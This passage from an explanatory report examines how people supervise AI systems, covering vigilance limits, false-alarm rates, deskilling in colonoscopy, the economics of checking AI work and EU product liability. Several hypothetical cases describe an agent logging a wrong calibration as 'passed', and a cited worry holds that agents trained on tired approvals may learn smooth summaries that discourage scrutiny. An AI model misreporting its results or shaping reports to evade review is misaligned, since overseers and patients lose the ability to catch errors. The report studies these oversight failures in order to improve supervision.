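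She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, make a similar argument about office work. People increasingly check work that they could not do themselves, while AI may remove the junior jobs in which they would have learned to judge it. The argument is philosophical, and they concede that the economic data are still unclear. But the concern also applies to QuEra's pilot, where the laser specialist who stopped Claude from following false leads presumably learned to recognise them by working on lasers himself.

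A supervisor can fail in three ways, which need different remedies. The pharmacy technician may stop looking at the agent's log (a lapse of vigilance). She may see a suspicious reading but trust the agent's note that all is well (undue deference). Or she may recognise the problem but no longer know how to calibrate the balance by hand (loss of skill).

### Watching a system that rarely fails

Citing laboratory studies by Mackworth from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She gives no figures for how far detection falls, and the limit may not apply to busier work, such as checking a stream of qubit plots. But it fits the case of a technician watching an agent that is almost always right. Requiring the technician to keep a log does not solve the problem, because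 people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also change how people search an image. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when software marked possible growths in the bowel. This may be efficient when the software marks everything important, but a doctor who searches less of the image is less likely to find what the software missed.

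Good automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose the pharmacy's balance is slowly failing and the agent corrects it a little more each morning. The display shows 100.00 every day until the balance can't be adjusted any further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in what they control. Here, an alarm on the size of the correction would reveal the trend weeks before an alarm on the final reading.

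### Why only one alarm in 22 is real

Alarms spare people from watching constantly, but when errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a program monitors 100,000 calibrations from many pharmacies, and 100 of them are wrong. If it catches 95% of the wrong ones and also flags 2% of the sound ones, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
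| Wrong calibrations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound calibrations | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about one in 22. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the share of sound cases flagged.

A pharmacist who has investigated 21 false alarms for each real one will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm after a glance. If she dismisses half of the real alarms, she and the program together catch about 48 of the 100 errors. A better agent would make her job harder, because if the agent made only one error in 10,000, only about one alarm in 210 would be real.

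Catching more errors barely improves these odds. Even if a program caught all 100, only one in 21 of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 0.2% of sound cases instead of 2%, about one alarm in three would be real.

A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose the balance automatically weighs a second reference weight after each alarm, before anyone calls the pharmacist. If this check also catches 95% of errors and flags 2% of sound cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's, about 90 real alarms and 40 false ones reach her. More than two in three are then real, but about five more errors are missed.

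### Deference to a wrong answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, can affect even people who are paying attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that language models may strengthen this bias because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes two controlled tests of whether doctors can supervise AI. In a randomised study from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from a deliberately biased AI. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In the other study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

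*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a more recent online test of physicians. If the model is usually right, doctors who follow it will do better on average but still adopt some of its mistakes.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) estimates how often this happens. In a randomised crossover trial, pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. They were less accurate with AI in 32 observations (0.6% of the total), and 12 of these (0.2% of the total) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved with AI more often than it declined.

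These percentages are reassuring about the tool as a whole, but they are weak evidence of how well the pathologists supervised it, because they include all the cases in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 10% of the roughly 5,300 observations that the percentages imply, the pathologists adopted about 2% of its errors. If it was wrong in only 1%, they adopted about 23%. A trial of supervision should therefore report what people did in the cases where the AI was wrong.

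People also reject good advice. *AI Consilium* cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Staff therefore need to know which kinds of case the system gets wrong, because simply teaching them to distrust AI could make their decisions worse.

Workplace pressure can make experts more likely to defer to AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. A hospital that questions doctors only when they overrule the AI will add to this pressure.

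### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

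The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about one extra patient in 17.

That is far from certain, because doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure. The patients in the second period were about three years younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not rule out an effect of workload. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani,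 a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that tiredness or lack of time could explain the result. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted examinations from the same months. This is also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials partly because it has made the doctors it is compared with worse at working without it. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered both rates.

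Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a more convenient but less established measure than adenoma detection.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
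| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the later unassisted work took place | On days between AI days | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the software is gone. This is plausible and fits Osmani's idea of changed habits, but the trial is too small to rule out lasting harm. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

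These studies justify measuring how well experts perform without AI wherever it is in regular use, but they do not establish that AI makes experts lose their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study.

### Two critiques from 2026

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough for effective oversight. Their report for the research institute Data & Society sets out four requirements:

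- knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do
- observation of what it is doing
- control over what it may do
- intervention in time to correct it

They argue that developers focus on intervention because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But without that account, a user may not know when to press the button.

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on data from fruit flies. In one task, an agent had to compare the flies' movement with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those values across the group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

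The case shows that a correct answer can come from a method that would fail on the next dataset. It also shows that reviewing the work afterward can be effective, at least when experts have time. But such a review can take a lot of work. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

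Passi and Singh therefore want developers to show supervisors a few useful signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. A researcher at the laboratory used a plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately when it walks. If they don't, something is wrong with the analysis. But he said such a plot can still look right when an agent confuses two programming languages' numbering systems and shifts every label by one video frame. A fixed check against a few frames with known labels would be a better defence against that error.

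Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They worry that relying on agents weakens the attention and judgement people need to supervise them. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which companies train agents on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, the next agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

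The two critiques are not fully independent, because Passi co-wrote both. Passi and Singh describe cases without measuring how often such failures occur. Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people using AI to write essays rather than supervising an agent. Their warning about a feedback loop is reasonable, but they present the loop as a potential problem and do not measure it.

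Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work proceeds. This difference is real, but it applies less to agents whose work people can review without time pressure and reverse.

### Practice, drills and workload limits

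Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, including regular work without AI, planted errors, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but don't test them. Some remedies could also backfire. Bainbridge described how a solution can make a problem worse, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this idea to the human factors profession's own standard tools, such as training and procedures.

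Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. In the Polish study, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations without the software after it was introduced, which makes the study an unplanned and imperfect test of a similar approach. If AI did cause the fall in detection, alternating between assisted and unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which unassisted detection did not fall over three years of AI use, although doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

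Ordinary unassisted work may be poor practice because it gives little feedback. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. Practice on recorded examinations with known answers would show him what he missed. At the pharmacy, a weekly manual calibration would take little effort, and checking it against the second reference weight would show at once whether it was right. QuEra's engineers could practise restoring a lock by hand on the company's testbed. Bainbridge cautions that no simulator can reproduce unknown faults, so people also need to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong.

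Planted errors test both vigilance and deference, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

The pharmacy could reduce this risk by planting errors in copies of old records instead of making the agent fail, and by telling technicians afterwards which errors were planted. If it planted 20 errors in every 1,000 records and the agent made one real error in the same number, about 95% of the errors technicians saw would be artificial, and they would need to know this to judge the agent fairly. The pharmacy would also need many planted errors to measure precisely how many a technician catches. A technician who catches ten out of ten could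 still be missing up to 26% of such errors, and it would take about 60 catches in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people record their own decision before they see the AI's. The Swedish radiologists did something similar by looking at each mammogram before turning on the software's marks. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors in both groups did better than those with conventional resources, but a better average does not show that they caught more of the AI's errors.

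Organisations also need to limit how many systems one person supervises. If each system raises two alarms an hour and each alarm takes three minutes to handle, ten systems take up the supervisor's whole hour. Even five may be too many, because a power cut can stop all of them at once and the supervisor can rescue only one at a time. If each rescue takes ten minutes and harm begins after 30, the supervisor can cover three systems. If each rescue also requires 15 minutes to find out what the system has been doing, the supervisor can cover only one.

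Bainbridge argues that a process whose failures develop within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, they should not build the process.

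## When does handing over a task pay?

Drills, planted errors and limits on how many systems one person supervises cost money. Handing over a task pays when the expert time saved is worth more than these costs plus the cost of the AI's mistakes. Silent errors often determine whether it does, because one of them can cost more than thousands of successful runs save.

### The cost of one event

Suppose a laser loses its lock. If an expert restores it, the event costs h, the value of her time. If an AI system restores it, the expected cost is

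a + p × c + q × L,

where a is the running cost per event, p the share of events that end in a visible failure, c the cost of calling someone out, q the share that end in a silent error, and L the loss from each silent error. Handing over pays when this sum is less than h. Setting the two equal gives the break-even silent-error rate:

q = (h − a − p × c) ÷ L.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
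| h | $15 | 7.5 minutes of an expert's time at $120 an hour |
| a | $0.10 | A fixed controller that costs little to run |
| p | 5/700 | The misses in QuEra's tests |
| c | $300 | An engineer's call-out |
| L | $50,000 | A long computation ruined by a wrong lock |

The failure rate and the expert's minutes come from QuEra, but the dollar figures are assumptions. Visible failures cost 5/700 × $300 = $2.14 per event, which leaves a saving of $12.76. The break-even rate is therefore

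12.76 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.000255,

or about one silent error in 3,900 events.

QuEra's program made no silent errors in 700 trials. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates above about 0.43%, and at that rate silent errors would cost $214 per event, far more than the $12.76 saved. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below break-even would take about 11,800 trials without a silent error.

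QuEra could probably run a larger test. At one trial a minute, 11,800 trials would take just over eight days.

### Why the stakes matter more than the labour

The saving stays at $12.76 per event in every row of this table. Only the loss from a silent error changes.

| Loss per silent error | Break-even rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 39 | about 120 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 390 | about 1,200 |
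| $50,000 | 1 in 3,900 | about 11,800 |
| $1 million | 1 in 78,000 | about 235,000 |

QuEra's 700 trials would justify handing over the task if a silent error cost less than about $3,000. An error in a short job that the customer can rerun might fall below that limit. If an error cost $1 million, even a very good controller would be hard to justify by the labour it saves.

Average costs can also mislead a small organisation. A clinic that would close after a single $1 million claim can't spread the loss over 78,000 events, so it should demand a lower error rate than the formula gives.

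Whether handing over a task pays also depends on the value of the expert's time. At night, when every lost lock means a $300 call-out, h rises from $15 to $300 and the break-even rate becomes about one in 170. Showing that the controller meets that rate would take only about 500 error-free trials, so QuEra's test would be large enough if the customer's laser behaves like the testbed's. The controller could therefore be worth using at night before there is enough evidence to use it by day.

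So far the formula assumes that the expert never makes a silent error. If she makes one every 2,000 events, the AI can make about one every 1,300 and still break even. An organisation should therefore measure its experts' errors as well as the AI's.

### Downtime, set-up and review

Downtime can cost more than labour. If an idle machine costs $10 a minute, an expert who takes 7.5 minutes to fix it costs $75 in lost time. QuEra's controller takes at most about 14 seconds, which costs roughly $2. If each failed recovery leaves the machine idle for an hour, that adds about $4 per event on average. The controller then saves about $68 in downtime on top of the $13 in labour, and the break-even rate becomes about one in 620. But the total saving depends on how often the lock fails. QuEra reports that its production machine, Aquila, already runs more than 99% of the time, which leaves less than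 88 hours of downtime a year from all causes.

A task has to recur often enough for the savings to cover the set-up cost. If developing and testing the controller costs $30,000, the labour saving of $12.76 per event covers it after about 2,350 events, before counting any silent errors. One laser that loses its lock daily would take more than six years to reach that number, while ten such lasers would take eight months. The employer also saves money only if the expert does something useful with the time, rather than drawing the same salary to wait beside the machine.

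Review adds a cost to every event but catches some of the silent errors. If a review costs v and catches a share s of them, the break-even rate becomes

q = (h − a − p × c − v) ÷ ((1 − s) × L).

With a $5 review that catches 90% of silent errors, the AI breaks even at a silent error rate of about one in 645, compared with one in 3,900 without review. If the reviewer grows careless and catches only 20%, the rate has to be below one in 5,200. A careless review is worse than none because it costs nearly as much as a good one and prevents few errors.

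A review is worth doing when its cost, v, is less than s × q × L, the loss it prevents on average. The Hand formula, an influential American test for negligence, similarly compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* notes that law students may doubt whether anyone can put meaningful numbers on these terms in most cases. That doubt applies here too, especially to L, so an organisation should repeat the calculation with several values before relying on the answer.

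### Verification as the scarce input

Cheaper AI lowers a, but it doesn't make it any easier to find out q. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the economy around this difference. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human experts:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience.

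Having to wait to see whether the work was right counts against handing it over, because whoever approved it remains answerable until any error comes to light. For a wrongly renewed prescription, that may take months. An experienced doctor might foresee the problem, but she also earns more, so checking becomes more expensive if wages rise with experience faster than checking time falls.

Catalini and colleagues then give each task a verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to check it. If AI does the task more cheaply than a person and checking fits the budget, the task falls in what they call the safe industrial zone. If checking costs more than the budget, the task is in the runaway risk zone, where a firm may rationally use the AI without checking because others will bear much of the loss. They expect this zone to grow and warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence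 when both make the same mistakes.

The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no new data, and part of its conclusion follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can perform, such as running a software test, as ordinary execution, so the "verification" that remains is always human and scarce. QuEra's automatic wavelength check would also count as execution. The theory is most useful for tasks that have no automatic check, and it gives organisations a good reason to develop one.

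### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of data that the theory lacks. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

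| | Before | Towards the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, and the number without human review had risen ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

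The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing reviews may never have caught much, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The study is good evidence that human review became scarce, but it cannot show what the company lost as a result.

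It is also hard to say how much of the extra output came from AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times at the usage levels of April 2026. They consider this closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending.

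For one of the tools, that spending rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from less than $2 to roughly $19 per pull request. That is still cheap for a change that might take an engineer hours. But an agent that cost $19 to restore a laser's lock would cost more than a $15 expert even if it made no mistakes, so the assumed $0.10 suits a fixed controller much better than a live agent.

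Open-source projects show similar strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that contributors closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review, although 67.5% came from people who did not own the code they were changing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

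### When the worker gains and the employer loses

The person who decides whether to check the AI's work may not bear all the consequences of an error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task himself, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. With their default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to his employer, who also counts only 30% of any effort the worker saves.

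Suppose AI saves him 2.5 units of effort, and he is too poor at spotting its errors for checking to be worthwhile:

- Worker: 2.5 − 0.10 × 14 = a gain of 1.1
- Employer: 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.10 × 26 = a loss of 1.85

He hands over the task without being lazy or mistaken about the AI. In the model, a slight change in his ability or the AI's can also make him switch abruptly from doing everything himself to checking nothing. A better AI can therefore reduce the quality of the work if it leads people who check badly to stop doing the task themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding checks that the employer can observe. Rewarding people for the errors they find could help, but rewarding each approval would encourage them to approve work faster.

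The paper also applies the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts on every finding in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% without AI. The difference is only two cases out of 38, so the example illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy but doesn't show that AI made the clinician less accurate.

### Who will train the next experts?

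Routine work also trains people, and the cost per event doesn't include the value of that training. QuEra writes that physicists have passed the know-how for lasers like its own from student to student for more than twenty years, and that this know-how can now be built into a controller. This helps laboratories without a specialist, but it also removes some of the practice that trains new ones.

A current specialist's job is safer in the short run. If a laser lost its lock ten times a day, the controller would save her 75 minutes a day, only part of her job, and she could spend that time supervising the AI's next project. Catalini and colleagues warn of a longer-term "Codifier's Curse", in which experts' corrections are used to train their replacements. The Beijing quantum team deliberately did something similar by adding each expert intervention to its agent's library. An individual expert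 may gain by selling her knowledge, even if experts as a group end up with less work.

Beginners may lose sooner. Catalini and colleagues describe how expertise changes over time with a simple equation:

change in expertise = routine work + deliberate practice − d × existing expertise,

where d is the rate at which expertise fades. In the long run, expertise settles at total practice divided by d, so halving the practice eventually halves the expertise. If it fades by 10% a year, half of this fall happens in about seven years. By then, a manager who approved the handover may have moved on, and the yearly accounts will have shown only savings. The equation treats every hour of practice as equally useful, though, and an hour on well-chosen simulated faults may teach more than a hundred uneventful recoveries.

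Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that whom novices learn from also matters. In his model, each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. If automation lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, some novices go to weaker experts and later become weaker experts themselves. Output rises immediately, but growth can slow even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Novices can't pay the best experts to take them on, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they have yet to learn.

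The effect reverses if automation saves so much supervision time that the best experts take on more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better. A study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Catalini and colleagues cite, found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This figure measures employment rather than skill, and nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners went or what they learned there.

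An employer could pay for training directly by reserving one laser recovery in ten for trainees. This would give up a tenth of the labour saving, or about $1.28 per event, and add the cost of slower recoveries. Training on a testbed would avoid most of the downtime. The sum is small, but an employer may refuse to pay it if trainees are likely to leave for a competitor.

### When others bear the harm

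The operator of an AI system may save the labour while someone else suffers most of the loss. Suppose a silent error costs $50,000 in total, but the operator pays only $5,000 of it and its customers pay the rest. The operator breaks even at one error in 390, whereas everyone together breaks even at one in 3,900. With one error in 1,000, the average result per event is:

| | Labour saving | Cost of silent errors | Net result |
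|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $12.76 | $5 | gain of $7.76 |
| Customers | $0 | $45 | loss of $45 |
| Everyone together | $12.76 | $50 | loss of $37.24 |

The operator would choose to hand over the task even though its customers would lose far more than it would gain. Lower prices might compensate them, but only if they know about the risk and can switch to another provider. A patient in the pharmacy example can't know about the risk or switch.

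Economists and lawyers often ask who could have prevented a harm most cheaply, and call that party the least-cost avoider. If that party must bear the loss, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Which party is the least-cost avoider depends on the failure. Suppose 100 pharmacies use the same calibration agent and need an alarm for unusually large corrections. The supplier is the least-cost avoider here because it could build one alarm for all of them for $20,000, while separate alarms at $2,000 each would cost $200,000. But each pharmacy is better placed to notice that someone has dropped its reference weight, since the supplier never sees the weight.

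Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* argues that, of the parties who respond to the threat of liability, the businesses that make and deploy AI can prevent physical injuries most cheaply. *Liability for Robots* favours making operators pay for their own negligence and manufacturers pay for accidents not caused by anyone's negligence, which gives manufacturers a reason to invest in safer designs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes considering both who can prevent harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Considering resources is useful because a small supplier may be able to prevent an error cheaply but be unable to compensate anyone for it.

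The person closest to an accident may not be the least-cost avoider, even if she looks like it afterward. Suppose a pharmacist approves an agent's log of 1,000 calibrations, and one wrong calibration leads to a wrong dose. She could not have known which calibration was wrong, so one extra weighing would not have been enough. To prevent the error, she would have had to repeat all 1,000 at $15 each, for a total of $15,000.

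## Who answers in law when the AI gets it wrong?

Suppose a hospital in the European Union buys new infusion pumps in 2027. Each pump contains an AI agent, licensed from a software company, that recalibrates the flow sensor every night. One night the agent gets a setting wrong but logs the calibration as successful. In the morning, a hospital engineer approves the log along with 200 others. That afternoon the pump gives a patient twice the displayed dose of a strong painkiller, and she is left with brain damage.

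She could seek compensation from the software company, the pump's manufacturer, the hospital or the engineer. If she can show that the agent's software was defective and made the pump unsafe, both companies will normally owe her compensation however careful they were, and the engineer's approval will not reduce it. But courts have not settled when a rare mistake by an AI amounts to a defect, or how much of the compensation the hospital should ultimately pay.

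### Four legal routes

| Route | What has to be shown | Who is exposed in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | All four |
| Strict product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The software company and the manufacturer |
| Regulatory duty | An organisation broke a safety rule | Both companies and the hospital |
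| Contract | One party broke its promise to another | Mainly the companies and the hospital, against each other |

Only the first two routes are likely to bring this patient any money. A regulator's fine goes to the state, and the contracts mostly determine how the companies and the hospital share the cost.

A negligence claim against the engineer would depend on what a competent engineer would have done with the same log. If the log recorded only "passed", she had little reason to doubt the result. The claim would be much stronger if the log showed that the sensor's correction had doubled overnight and she approved it anyway. Even then, the hospital would usually pay the damages, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. She could still lose her job or be disciplined by her professional body.

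The patient may do better to argue that the hospital itself was careless, because it gave one engineer 200 logs to approve and never had anyone measure the flow with a separate instrument. But she would have to prove carelessness under national law, which differs between countries. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill such gaps, then withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

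### Strict liability for software

Her claim against the companies is easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and settles an old argument by counting software as a product, whether it runs inside a device or in the cloud. A company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

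The pump's manufacturer is liable for the whole pump, including the agent it built in. The software company is also liable if its component made the pump defective. This liability is joint and several, so the patient can collect the full amount from either company, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. If the software company has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer pays the full amount. The manufacturer can also agree in advance not to recover the money from a small software company.

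Neither company can limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a damages cap like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would have no effect on a claim under the Directive.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A company that can still update its pumps after selling them therefore remains exposed to liability when an update makes the agent worse.

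The hospital is not normally liable under the Directive, because it only uses the pump. That could change if its own staff had an AI model write a new calibration program, as QuEra did for its laser. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. Nobody knows yet how courts will apply this definition to a hospital's engineering department, so a hospital should take legal advice before having AI write such a program.

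The Directive protects only natural persons, and mainly covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would not help a company whose long quantum computation was ruined by a laser locked at the wrong frequency. That company would have to rely on its contract or, in some countries, on a negligence claim.

### When is a wrong calibration a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test will be harder to apply to an agent that calibrates correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 than it was to a cracked valve. The manufacturer could argue that no device is perfect and that its agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineers who used to do the job. The patient could answer that a pump that doubles a dose without warning is unsafe, however rarely it happens.

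The recitals, which explain the Directive's articles and guide their interpretation, favour the patient on several points. Expectations of safety are especially high for life-sustaining devices. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a line in the manual about occasional calibration errors would not be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. I expect many courts would find the pump defective, but the recitals don't set a permissible error rate.

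The makers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries may exclude this defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for nearly all products, so the same injury from the same pump could lead to different results in the two countries.

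### How a patient proves what the software did

Because the patient cannot inspect the agent, the Directive allows a court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If they don't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

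A further presumption, the most important for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a flow test from the same morning showing that the pump was accurate.

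Germany has gone further. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties the claimant has not sued, such as suppliers and software providers. But if a third party refuses, the court does not presume a defect.

These rules help only a patient who suspects the pump. A silent error is logged as "passed", and her doctors may blame the overdose on her illness or on a nurse. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the pump went on sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that keeps calibration records for only a year could destroy evidence that she needs to prove her claim and the manufacturer needs to defend itself.

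### Which products and countries the new rules cover

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will be in use for about ten years, as Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes.

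A hospital may therefore have identical-looking pumps that fall under different laws. A software update could also bring an old pump under the Directive, which treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied. For example, a 2028 update that adds an AI agent to a 2024 pump and creates a new hazard may count as a substantial modification. Courts will decide whether a particular update qualifies.

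Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In a count published less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that progress varied widely:

| Stage | Number of member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps, but no published draft | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

Germany published its act on 27 October. The Irish government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that no draft law had appeared. Delay matters to patients because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Until then, courts must read existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and an injured person may have a claim against the state for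 its delay.

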